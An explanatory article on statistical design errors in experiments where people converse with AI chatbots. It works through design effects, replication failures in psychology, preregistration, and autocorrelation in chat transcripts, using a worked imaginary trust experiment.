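# Statistical design pitfalls in multi-turn human-AI interaction experiments

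## How data from conversations with AI are structured, and why it matters

In a multi-turn human-AI interaction experiment, people exchange several messages with an AI system, usually a chatbot running on a large language model (LLM), and researchers measure how the exchange affects them. The outcome may be how much participants trust the system, whether they change a political opinion, or whether they make better decisions with its help. The results inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI systems. Yet *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a framework of 33 recommendations for such trials, describes a field with virtually no established standards of practice.

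The data come in layers. A turn is one message from the participant and the AI's reply. A conversation is an unbroken series of turns between one participant and one partner, and a session is one sitting, which may include several conversations. The top layer is the participant, whose attitude, trust or behaviour the researchers want to know about. A data file usually has one row per turn, decision or rating, so a few dozen people can produce hundreds or thousands of rows. Many of the problems with these experiments start when analysts treat the number of rows as the sample size.

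### Why researchers test whole conversations with people

Evaluating a chatbot without human participants is much cheaper than evaluating it with them. Researchers can give the model exam questions or have a second LLM play the user. The reasons not to rely on these methods alone are mostly empirical.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 adults in the UK up to two everyday medical scenarios each and asked them which conditions might explain the symptoms and what kind of care to seek. Three groups could consult an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People consulting the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group did better. The transcripts help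 explain why people using the models did worse than the models alone. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's opening message left out important symptoms, and people often failed to include a model's correct suggestion in their final answer.

Bean and colleagues then reran the study with an LLM in the patient's role. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, and did well in different scenarios than people did. The models tested date from 2024, and newer ones would probably score higher on their own, but only a study with users can show whether their users would also do better.

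*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for customer service. The study replaced the simulated customers with 451 people in a benchmark where an AI agent handles airline and shop requests, and compared these people with 31 LLM simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake, which made the agent look more successful than it was with people. On a 0–100 index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 when one group of humans was measured against another.

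Researchers probably can't just subtract the exaggeration, because it isn't constant. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones. The simulated users were also poorer stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English than for other speakers.

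Another reason to study conversations is that testing only single messages can underestimate how persuasive an LLM is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults either talked with an LLM for two to ten turns or read a persuasive 200-word message it had written. Conversation moved opinions 41% more than the static message with one model and 52% more with another. In one of the studies, more than a third of the immediate effect of conversation remained a month later.

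Researchers have good reasons to study people talking with chatbots, but these conversations produce data with a more awkward structure than survey data.

### An imaginary experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether a warm chatbot earns more trust than a neutral one. They recruit 40 participants and randomly assign 20 to each version, or condition. Each participant has one 15-turn conversation, and a rater scores how much trust the participant's message expresses in each turn, from 0 to 100. The data file has 40 × 15 = 600 rows, one per turn. The scores have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 20 points. The warm group averages 54 and the neutral group 50.

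Judging whether a difference of 4 points is more than luck requires a few standard terms. The standard error of a result measures how much it would vary if the researchers repeated the study many times with new participants. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two chatbots had the same effect. When the p-value falls below a chosen threshold, usually 5%, researchers call the result significant. If there is no real effect, that result is a false positive. A sound test at the 5% level produces a false positive, on average, in one out of twenty studies where there is no real effect. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists.

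An analyst who treats the file as 600 separate observations, 300 per condition, gets a standard error of 20 × √(1/300 + 1/300) = 1.63 points. The difference is then 2.45 standard errors, the p-value is 0.014, and the warm chatbot seems to have worked.

### Why 600 turns are not 600 observations

However, only 40 people took part. Some are trusting by temperament and score high on nearly every turn, while others are suspicious and score low whichever chatbot they get. A rater who has seen five turns from a suspicious participant will learn little from the sixth. Each participant's turns form a cluster, the statistical term for a group of observations that are alike because they share a source.

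We can calculate the size of the problem by splitting up the variance. The variance is the standard deviation squared, or 20² = 400. Some of it is between participants, who differ in their average level of trust, and the rest is within each participant, from turn to turn. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that is between participants. If the ICC is 0.3, the variance is 120 between participants and 280 within them.

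Averaging one person's 15 scores smooths out the variation from turn to turn, but does nothing about that person's temperament, which is the same in all 15. The variance of the average is therefore 120 + 280/15 = 138.7. Had the scores come from 15 unrelated people, it would have been 400/15 = 26.7. Clustering has multiplied the variance by 138.7/26.7, or 5.2. In general, with m scores per participant and a total variance of σ²:

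variance of a participant's average = ICC × σ² + (1 − ICC) × σ²/m = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ICC]

The expression in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimate. With 15 turns and an ICC of 0.3, it is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2. Averaging over the 20 people in a group divides both variances by 20, so the same factor applies to the difference between the groups. Dividing the number of rows by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would carry as much information. Here it is 600/5.2, or about 115.

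Because standard errors grow with the square root of the variance, the correct standard error is √5.2 = 2.28 times the analyst's, or 3.72 points instead of 1.63. The 4-point difference is then only 1.07 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.29, which is little evidence of a real difference.

The same arithmetic gives the false positive rate. The analyst declares significance whenever the difference exceeds 1.96 of the too-small standard errors, which is only 1.96/2.28 = 0.86 of the correct ones. If warmth had no effect, a normally distributed difference would still fall more than 0.86 standard errors from zero, and so be declared significant, in about 39% of such experiments.

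For the same 600 turns, other values of the ICC give the following:

| ICC | Design effect | Effective sample size | False positive rate of a nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 600 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 353 | 13% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 250 | 21% |
| 0.3 | 5.2 | 115 | 39% |
| 0.6 | 9.4 | 64 | 52% |
| 1 | 15.0 | 40 | 61% |

An ICC of 0.3 is an assumption, though not an extreme one. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), a study of how users perceive messages from an LLM, reports ICCs for 17 ratings. The lowest is 0.23, for empathy, the highest is 0.81, and the other fifteen lie between 0.53 and 0.67. These are people's own ratings rather than a rater's scores of single turns, so the values may not carry over exactly, but they suggest that 0.3 could well be too low.

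Even a small ICC matters when clusters are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a medical statistics paper, gives an example with an ICC of 0.01. To account for clustering, the standard error needs to grow by about 4% with 10 observations per cluster and by 41% with 100. With 1,000, it more than triples. Long chat transcripts can easily have hundreds of turns.

The formula simplifies by treating any two turns from the same participant as equally similar. In a real conversation, neighbouring turns tend to be the most similar, a pattern called autocorrelation.

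### The unit of randomisation and the unit of analysis

The imaginary experiment randomly assigned people, not turns, to chatbots. The participant is therefore the unit of randomisation, but the analyst used the turn as the unit of analysis, and this mismatch causes the false positives. With only 20 people per group, random assignment can leave one group more trusting than the other, and scoring each person 15 times does not reduce that imbalance.

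A between-participant treatment, where each person meets only one condition, is the worst case because each person's temperament then affects only one side of the comparison. Suppose instead that all 40 people had talked to both chatbots, spending half their turns with each. A suspicious participant would lower both averages by about the same amount, so the difference between them would hardly change. With the same 600 turns, the correct standard error would be about 1.37 points, below the 1.63 that the naive analyst calculates. The naive analyst would then be too cautious, getting false positives in about 2% of studies instead of 5% and missing more real effects.

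This protection holds only if the warm chatbot works about equally well on everyone. In *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect*, Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015) simulated experiments in which every cluster received both treatments. When clusters differed only in their average level, ignoring those differences reduced statistical power, by about 25% in a small study of a small effect. When the effect varied between clusters and the analysis ignored that variation, false positive rates rose to between 20% and 50%, depending on how much the effect varied and how many observations each cluster held.

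*A solution to dependency* (2014), an earlier paper from the same group, found that 53% of 314 neuroscience articles in five well-known journals had several observations from a single research object, which is when researchers can make the error of treating dependent observations as independent. For conversations with LLMs, *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) looked at about 30 papers with turn-level statistics and found 26 that did not correct for dependence between turns.

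A mismatch between the units of randomisation and analysis does not always invalidate a finding, however. Bean and colleagues randomised people but compared responses, 600 per group, and many participants had given two. With two responses per person, the design effect cannot exceed 2, and at an ICC of 0.3 it is 1.3. Their main finding, that people with an LLM named fewer relevant conditions than the control group, had a p-value below 0.001. Even if everyone's two responses were identical in quality (an ICC of 1), a p-value of 0.001 would rise only to about 0.02. The same oversight would have been serious with 15 responses per person.

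### Three repairs

The simplest fix is to calculate one average per participant and compare the 20 averages in one group with the 20 in the other. The participant is then the unit of both randomisation and analysis, so an ordinary t-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages, is valid.

With cluster-robust standard errors, the analyst keeps all 600 rows and the estimated difference stays at 4 points, but the calculation of its uncertainty changes. The analyst adds up each participant's deviations before measuring how much those totals vary, which allows for any pattern of correlation among one person's turns.

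A mixed-effects model, also called a multilevel model, is a regression that estimates both the average effect and the variation between clusters. Its basic form has a random intercept, which lets each participant have a different average level of trust. If each participant experiences both conditions, the analyst can add a random slope, which lets the treatment effect vary between participants too.

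Analysing cluster averages and fitting a mixed-effects model often give the same result. In *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, McNabb and Murayama (2021) simulated 12 clusters of 10 observations, half in each condition, and analysed them both ways. Each method gave a t-value of 2.68 and a p-value of 0.023. The results match exactly whenever clusters are equal in size, as they are in the chatbot experiment. Choosing between the methods is harder when participants also share partners or topics.

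All three work best with many clusters. In *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials*, a simulation study of medical trials, mixed-effects models with six clusters and no small-sample correction had false positive rates of 8.4% to 8.6%. Generalised estimating equations, a regression method normally used with cluster-robust standard errors, had a rate of 18.5%. With 70 clusters, all the rates were 6% or below. An experiment with 40 participants falls between these two cases, so a small-sample correction is still worth making, but the excess error left to correct is small compared with an error rate of 39%.

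Correct analysis can't make up for information that the study didn't collect. Even when analyzed correctly, the imaginary experiment has only about 18% power to detect a true difference of 4 points. Lengthening the conversations from 15 turns to 150 would raise that to about 20%, because differences in temperament between participants remain however long they talk. Doubling the number of participants, with 15 turns each, would raise it to about 32%. A fixed budget is therefore usually better spent on more participants than on more turns, unless the research question is about long conversations.

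### Five pitfalls

The most common pitfall in this research is treating dependent rows as independent. It takes other forms when participants return for several sessions or share a conversation partner, and four other pitfalls accompany it.

Researchers may vary the topic, reply length and the chatbot's apparent gender along with its warmth, creating more interaction terms than they can reliably estimate with 40 people. An interaction is the amount by which the effect of one factor changes with the level of another. Groups may also be very unequal, say 36 people with the neutral chatbot and four with the warm one, so the comparison depends heavily on those four. In differential attrition, participants drop out at different rates or for different reasons in the two conditions, so random assignment no longer ensures that the groups are comparable. Researchers may also score each turn for trust,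 warmth, agreement and a dozen other qualities, test every one at the 5% level, and report only the significant results.

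## What psychology's replication projects found

In a single study, a false positive looks just like a true finding. The harm from weak designs becomes visible only when researchers replicate many published studies, which means repeating them with new data. Psychologists have done this on a large scale. The studies they repeated date from 2018 or earlier, before LLM chatbots were in wide use, but they had small samples, flexible analyses and many interaction effects, all of which chatbot experiments can have too.

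### One hundred studies from 2008

In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported 100 replications of studies that three well-known psychology journals had published in 2008. Each team usually repeated the last experiment in an article and named one key result in advance. The teams used the original materials where they could, asked the original authors to comment on their plans, and registered those plans publicly. On average, the replications had 92% power to detect an effect of the size first reported.

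Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 replications should have been significant. Only 35 (36%) were.

The effects also shrank. Measured as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, they averaged 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications. In an experiment with two equal groups, that is like the difference between the group means falling from about 0.9 to 0.4 standard deviations. Success rates varied with the measure used. The replication teams judged that 39% of the effects had replicated, while 68% were statistically significant when each original study was pooled with its replication. Pooling overstates the evidence for the effects, though, if journals had mainly published studies that happened to find large ones.

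Interactions replicated less often than single-factor effects. Among significant original results, 23 of 49 single-factor effects replicated (47%), compared with 8 of 37 interactions (22%). With so few studies, the 95% confidence interval for this gap of 25 percentage points runs from about 6 to 45 points, and the two sets of studies may have differed in other ways. Still, statisticians would expect a gap in this direction because interactions need much larger samples, as the section on persuasion experiments with several factors explains.

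Half of the effects in cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter in social psychology. The Open Science Collaboration attributes the difference partly to weaker original effects in social psychology, and perhaps to cognitive psychologists' habit of testing each participant under several conditions, which makes effects easier to detect.

The strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the expertise of the original or replication team. Of the 32 original results with a p-value below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with about 15 of the other 65. The chatbot experiment's naive p-value of 0.014 would have put it in the second group even if its analysis had been correct.

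### A wider project in 2026

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The papers came from 54 journals in psychology, economics, education, business, political science and sociology. The replications had a median sample size of 545, compared with 206 in the original studies, and a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect.

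Tyner and colleagues found that 55% of claims replicated, or 49% when counted by paper. The two figures differ because some papers contributed several claims. Claims from the same paper may succeed or fail together, so the replication data were themselves clustered. The 55% figure treats claims from the same paper as independent, and the 49% figure treats them as fully dependent. Psychology's rate by paper was also 49%.

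The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The success rate ranged from 29% to 75%, depending on which of thirteen criteria defined success.

The second project could detect much smaller effects than the first. This alone might account for the rise from 36% to 49%, so the rise doesn't show that research had improved. A correlation of 0.197, the average in the 2015 replications, has a p-value of about 0.10 in a sample of 70, which is close to the median size of those replications. In a sample of 545, a correlation of only 0.10 has a p-value of 0.02.

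### Why small studies exaggerate

Some of the shrinkage would occur even if every researcher had analysed the data correctly. Suppose the warm chatbot in the imaginary experiment really raises trust by 4 points. With 20 people per group, a difference has to exceed about 7.5 points to be significant. About 18% of such experiments reach this threshold, and only because chance has pushed their estimates up. Their estimates average a little over 9 points, so if journals publish only these experiments, the published effect will be more than twice the true one.

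This exaggeration also misleads people planning replications. A team that believed the 9-point estimate would calculate that 40 people per group gave it 92% power, but its power to detect the true 4-point effect would be about 32%. The 92% power in the 2015 project has the same weakness because it assumes that the original effects were as large as reported. Some of the failed replications may therefore have missed small but real effects. Most probably did not, because their p-values were spread almost evenly, roughly as they would be if the true effects were zero.

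This objection applies less to the 2026 project, because its replications with newly collected data had a median power of about 94% to detect an effect three quarters the size of the original.

### Flexible analysis

Researchers also make choices during a study, such as when to stop recruiting and which participants to exclude. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) showed that such choices can produce statistically significant evidence for an impossible effect. In one experiment, students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, by their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard an instrumental piece (p = 0.040).

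The data were real, but the first write-up mentioned only 20 students and two songs. The full version disclosed 34 students, a third song and about a dozen measures, and said that the researchers had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. The result also depended on adjusting for the age of the students' fathers, and without that adjustment the p-value was 0.33.

To measure how much each kind of flexibility matters, Simmons and colleagues simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, starting from two conditions with 20 observations each. They counted how often at least one of the available analyses was significant:

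| Flexibility | False positives at the 5% level | False positives at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two correlated outcomes or their average | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Adding 10 observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Adjusting for gender or testing for an interaction with it | 11.7% | 2.7% |
| Running three conditions and choosing which to report | 12.6% | 2.8% |
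| The first three combined | 30.9% | 8.4% |
| All four combined | 60.7% | 21.5% |

Checking more often raises the false positive rate above the one in the second row. A researcher who starts with 10 observations per condition, tests after each additional one and stops at 50 gets a false positive 22% of the time.

All these simulated observations were independent. An analyst who treats turns in the chatbot experiment as independent has a false positive rate of 39% before making any flexible choices. Transcripts also allow more of these choices than most questionnaires do. The analyst can score every turn or only the last, leave out short conversations, or, if an LLM does the scoring, reword its instructions and easily run it again.

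A stricter threshold helps, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a p-value below 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI. But a stricter threshold does not seem to be enough on its own. As the last column of the table shows, a researcher who used all four kinds of flexibility would still get false positives 21.5% of the time at the 1% level. Formal corrections for multiple tests, which a later section covers, require a count of the tests, and Simmons and colleagues argue that nobody can say how many analyses a flexible researcher might have run. They proposed instead that authors set the rule for ending data collection in advance, list every measure and condition, and report the results with and without any exclusions or adjustments.

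### Choices that depend on the data

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain that a researcher can have the same problem after running only one test if the details of the analysis depend on the data. In one of their examples, about partisan differences in mathematical skill, the researcher could have reported an effect among men only, among women only, or a difference between the two. In a letter published in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing* (2018), the economics student Michael Wiebe asked whether this was simply multiple testing. This differs from multiple testing because the researcher may have run just one of these comparisons, but would have run another if the data had looked different.

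In the chatbot experiment, suppose an analyst plots the results for men and women, sees which sex shows the larger difference relative to its standard error, and tests only that one. If warmth has no effect, a test on either sex has a 5% chance of being significant. The analyst's chosen test will be significant whenever at least one of the two would be, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. This doubles the false positive rate, even though the paper truthfully reports one test.

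None of this requires intent to cheat. Gelman (2014) points out in *Questions about too good to be true* that an analysis can fit the researchers' general hypothesis even when they choose its details, such as which cases to exclude, based on the data.

### The case against the replications

Some psychologists blame the replications instead of the original studies. *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Gilbert, King and colleagues, 2016) alleges three statistical errors in the 2015 paper and argues that its data are consistent with high reproducibility. In their view, many replications departed too far from the original procedures or populations. Replications succeeded more often when the original authors had endorsed the protocol, which Gilbert and colleagues took as a sign that these departures had biased the other replications toward failure.

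In a blog post, deevybee (2018) notes that this inference assumes authors withheld their endorsement only because the protocol had changed, but that some had just not replied. Authors with little confidence in their own finding might also have been slower to endorse a replication.

The two sides also disagreed about how many replications should fail by chance alone. The psychologist Lakens (2016) thinks the 2015 paper invited the confusion by counting how often a replication's confidence interval contained the original effect, a figure with no reliable benchmark. In *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”*, Anderson, Bahnik and colleagues (2016) accuse the critics of statistical misconceptions, but accept that the data allow both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions and do not yet justify either. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*,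 Gilbert, King and colleagues welcome this as agreement that the project gave no grounds for pessimism.

The 2026 project weakens the case for blaming failed replications on poor execution. Some of its replications used existing datasets instead of recruiting new participants, so they could not have failed because someone ran the procedure badly. They succeeded at about the same rate as the replications with new participants, 51% compared with 48%. This evidence is only indirect because the two kinds of replication came from different mixes of disciplines, and an existing dataset can still describe a different population from the original study's.

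Changed settings are harder to rule out as a reason for failed replications. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and the right choice depends on what the original claim was about. Such changes surely explain some failures. They are a weaker explanation for why effects shrank in about 80% of cases in both projects, unless the original researchers tended to find the settings where their effects were strongest. Small published studies tend to exaggerate effects, so we would expect shrinkage even without that assumption.

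### What preregistration can fix

Researchers preregister a study by publishing its hypotheses, methods and planned analysis before they collect data, so readers can tell which tests they planned and which they thought of later. By 2018, when they published *False-Positive Citations*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn considered preregistration especially important for the integrity of experimental psychology. Vaccaro's *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes early evidence that preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This is what we would expect if preregistration reduces bias, but researchers who choose to preregister may differ from others in other respects too.

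Preregistration does not ensure that a study's test, measure or theory is sound. Preregistering a test that treats turns as independent would not lower that test's false positive rate. If the warm chatbot also writes longer replies, and people trust longer replies, every preregistered replication might find the same increase in trust, and every team might wrongly attribute it to warmth.

*Principles and Guidelines* similarly describes a well-identified effect on a poorly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question." It cites a critique by Vazire and colleagues, who argue that psychology's reformers concentrated on statistics at the expense of measurement, causal reasoning and generalisation. It therefore asks researchers to specify in advance how they expect the AI to affect people and what might go wrong, as well as their main outcome and analysis, and to report any departures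 from the plan. Nobody has yet shown that following this framework improves studies.

Vaccaro examines a different kind of experiment, in which all the subjects are AI agents. Researchers running these experiments can try another prompt or model in seconds, for pennies. To show the consequences, she tested whether LLMs exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an initial number pull later estimates towards it. She created 2,430 versions of the test by combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On an index where people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1, so a researcher could have picked versions that showed human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse.

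Vaccaro argues that preregistration is more necessary when experiments are this cheap, because a reader who reruns the published version learns nothing about the versions that the researchers tried and dropped. She is replying to researchers who think preregistration is pointless for such experiments because anyone can rerun them. A dishonest researcher could still explore first and register only what worked. Her template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models the researchers tried beforehand, so that hiding this exploration would at least require lying on the record. Because any single version is somewhat arbitrary, researchers can also preregister a set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results.

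Experiments with human participants are less exposed to this problem because recruiting people takes money and time. But researchers can still cheaply tune the chatbot on simulated users beforehand and rescore the transcripts afterwards. A useful preregistration for a study of conversations would therefore include the exact prompts for the chatbot and for any LLM that scores the transcripts. If the researchers randomised participants, it would also need to name the participant as the unit of analysis.

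### Repeating a study after the model has changed

The statistical lessons from psychology apply to conversations with AI because the arithmetic is the same whether participants talk to a person or a machine. Direct replication is harder with AI. A psychologist can reuse a questionnaire from 2008, but a company may withdraw a chatbot or change its behaviour while keeping its name. The company may even update the chatbot halfway through a study. If random assignment continues throughout, the comparison between conditions remains fair, but the result averages over two different systems.

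Under both 2026 proposals, researchers would record the exact version of the model, its settings and its prompts. This works best when the developer has released the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because other researchers can then keep a copy. Llama 3 and Command R+, two of the three models in Bean and colleagues' medical study, have released weights. A replication with the third, GPT-4o, depends on OpenAI continuing to offer the same version, because its weights have not been released.

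When a closed model disappears, other researchers can still check for flexible analysis by reanalysing the transcripts, if the original team saved and shared them. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. A result that survives reanalysis may still fail to replicate with new participants, and the framework reports that these two kinds of reliability are almost uncorrelated.

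The other option is to repeat the experiment with a current model. Like replacing Obama with the current president, this tests a general claim, here about warm chatbots, rather than a claim about one system. A failure to replicate is then hard to interpret. Suppose the original experiment found a difference of 9 points with 20 people per group (p = 0.02), and a replication with a newer model and 40 people per group finds 2 points (p = 0.45). This is weak evidence that warmth matters less with the newer model, because the two estimates differ by 7 points with a standard error of √(3.72² + 2.63²) = 4.56 points (p ≈ 0.12). The effect may depend on the model, or the first estimate may have been exaggerated and the effect may be the same for both models. To find out whether the model matters, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the old and new models in the same study while both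 are available, and recruit enough people to estimate an interaction.

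## Transcript studies: when each turn depends on the last

The design effect formula ignores the order of turns in a transcript. Neighbouring turns are usually the most alike because people respond to what they have just read. If the chatbot makes a mistake in turn 6, the participant may be annoyed in turn 7, slightly annoyed in turn 8 and no longer annoyed by turn 12. An LLM adds to this carry-over because it generates each reply from the conversation so far.

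The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between a score and the score one turn earlier. At 0, knowing one turn's score doesn't help predict the next. Near 1, the score barely changes, so each new turn adds little information. A negative value means high scores tend to come just before low ones.

The scoring method can create further dependence. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) had an LLM score each message with the three previous messages as context. Neighbouring scores therefore depend partly on the same text.

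### Running totals and rolling averages

Some measures would be autocorrelated even if nothing in the conversation carried over from one turn to the next. Suppose the number of compliments a chatbot pays varies randomly from turn to turn, and an analyst tracks the average over the last 20 turns. Consecutive averages share 19 of their 20 values, so they correlate at 19/20, or 0.95.

A running total is worse because it never drops earlier values. The total after 15 turns contains every value in the total after 14, so the two correlate at √(14/15), or 0.97. After 100 turns, the correlation between consecutive totals is 0.995. Running totals also never settle around a stable average, which most statistical corrections require. And two running totals will often rise together even if they are unrelated. For example, the total number of compliments and the total number of questions both grow as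 a conversation goes on.

An analyst can validly count the compliments in a whole conversation, which gives one number per conversation. But it is a mistake to record the running total at every turn and treat each value as a new observation.

### Measuring the problem in 202 conversations

Schessl measured the problem of dependence between turns directly, and also surveyed about 30 papers, finding no correction for it in 26. The other four built the order of turns into their models to some degree, but none adjusted its significance tests. Schessl did not reanalyse the papers' data, so the survey shows what researchers reported, not whether they were right.

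The study used 202 conversations between five German speakers and four chatbots (ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Claude). Each conversation had between 11 and 507 turn pairs (a user's message and the chatbot's reply), for a total of 11,639. Schessl calculated 66 measures for these turns, and an LLM gave each turn three yes-or-no labels, including whether the chatbot was being manipulative. Schessl then tested which measures correlated with which labels.

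Average autocorrelation ranged from 0.06 for embedding velocity to 0.93 for running totals. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and its velocity is how far it moves from one turn to the next. Rolling averages over 20 turns had the second-highest value, at 0.91.

Schessl found 81 significant correlations when pooling all the turns as if they were independent, even after adjusting for the number of tests. Correcting for dependence between turns left 47, 42% fewer.

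Schessl had also set aside 50 of the conversations to see which findings would replicate. The other 152 conversations produced 44 findings that passed the correction and 30 that failed it. Of those that passed, 25 (57%) replicated, compared with 9 (30%) of those that failed.

### The effective number of turns

To survive Schessl's correction, a finding had to pass two tests. One replaces the number of turns with an effective sample size, using a simple model of carry-over. In this model, each turn keeps a fraction ρ of the previous turn's deviation from the average and adds some new random variation. Scores one turn apart then correlate at ρ, scores two turns apart at ρ², and so on. In a long series of n turns with variance σ², this raises the variance of the average:

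variance of the average ≈ (σ²/n) × [1 + 2(ρ + ρ² + ρ³ + …)] = (σ²/n) × (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

The factor (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) does the same job as the design effect, and dividing n by it gives:

effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

Schessl gives an example with 200 turns, an autocorrelation of 0.8 and a correlation of r = 0.15 between a measure and a label. The usual test statistic, t = r × √((n − 2)/(1 − r²)), is 2.14, which gives a p-value of 0.034. Adjusting for autocorrelation reduces the effective sample size to 200 × 0.2/1.8, or about 22. The correlation is still 0.15, but t falls to 0.68 and the p-value rises to about 0.5 (0.51 in the paper).

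Short conversations make ρ hard to estimate, and the estimates tend to be too low. If the true value is 0.9, a 36-turn conversation (about the median here) will give an estimate about 0.1 too low on average.

The formula also misses lasting differences between conversations. Schessl estimated ρ within each conversation, which removes that conversation's average level. If nothing carried over from turn to turn in the warm-chatbot experiment, with its 600 turns and an ICC of 0.3, the estimate of ρ would be close to zero. The formula would then give an effective sample size of about 600, although the effective sample size for comparing the two chatbots is only about 115.

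### A correlation involves two series

A bigger problem is that this formula applies to the average of one series, while Schessl was testing the correlation between two series, a measure and a label.

To calculate a correlation, we multiply each turn's deviation in one series by its deviation in the other and average the products. If the series are unrelated, these products carry over to the next turn only to the extent that both series do. The product of the two autocorrelations therefore takes the place of ρ:

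effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂)/(1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this version to a 1935 paper by the statistician Bartlett. Schessl took the one-series formula from climate science, but climate researchers use the product when they test correlations, as in *A global survey of diurnal offshore propagation of rainfall* and *Seasonally-reversed trends in the subtropical Northwestern Pacific linked to asymmetric AMO influences*.

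Schessl's worked example leaves out the label's autocorrelation, but the answer depends on it:

| Autocorrelation of the label | Effective sample size | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 123 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 22 | 0.5 |

The one-series formula gives the same answer as the last row, where the label almost never changes. The formula suits an experiment in which each participant talks to only one version of the chatbot, because the analyst is then comparing averages, but it is too strict for a label that switches on and off during a conversation.

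If the labels were replaced with random ones, a pooled test of the most autocorrelated measure would keep its 5% false positive rate. Random labels have an autocorrelation of zero, so the product of the labels' and the measure's autocorrelations is zero too. Schessl incorrectly claimed in the paper that this test would give false positives about 70% of the time.

Ignoring autocorrelation can still produce many false positives when both series are autocorrelated. Afyouni and colleagues compared activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain, where any correlation must be due to chance. A test that ignored autocorrelation found about 35% of these correlations significant, while a test that allowed for it found 2.6% significant. The correction hardly changed the result when the first person's region, which was strongly autocorrelated, was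 paired with a region that had almost no autocorrelation, as the product formula predicts.

The product formula also assumes that the two series are unrelated. That is fine for testing whether a correlation exists, but it can give the wrong confidence interval when there is one. Afyouni and colleagues propose a longer formula that allows for a real correlation and for more complicated carry-over. It still requires the series to keep the same statistical behaviour throughout, which a running total doesn't do.

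### Resampling whole conversations

Schessl's other test was a bootstrap, which resamples the existing data to estimate how much a result would vary in new data. The computer draws 202 conversations at random from the original 202, putting each one back before the next draw, so some appear several times and others not at all. It pools their turns and calculates the correlation. After 2,000 rounds, it finds the share of correlations at or below zero and the share at or above zero. The p-value is twice the smaller share.

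This method needs no model of carry-over. It keeps each conversation whole, so the resampled data retain the autocorrelation of both the measure and the label, as well as any lasting differences between conversations. Resampling single turns would destroy all of this. The bootstrap avoids the error in the one-series formula, although some of the 34 lost findings may have failed under the formula but not under the bootstrap.

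The analysis treats the 202 conversations as independent, although only five people took part. One person's conversations probably resemble each other in vocabulary, topics and how the person reacts to a chatbot. Resampling people instead of conversations wouldn't work, because five people can form only 126 different resamples and any given person would be missing from about 33% of the draws.

More conversations from the same people wouldn't solve this. Suppose the correlation between a measure and manipulation varies between users with a standard deviation of 0.1. Even with unlimited transcripts from five users, the 95% confidence interval for the average user's correlation would extend about 0.12 either side of the estimate, which is more than Schessl's correlation of 0.08 for embedding velocity. The results can describe these few people's conversations precisely, but they are weak evidence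 about chatbot users in general.

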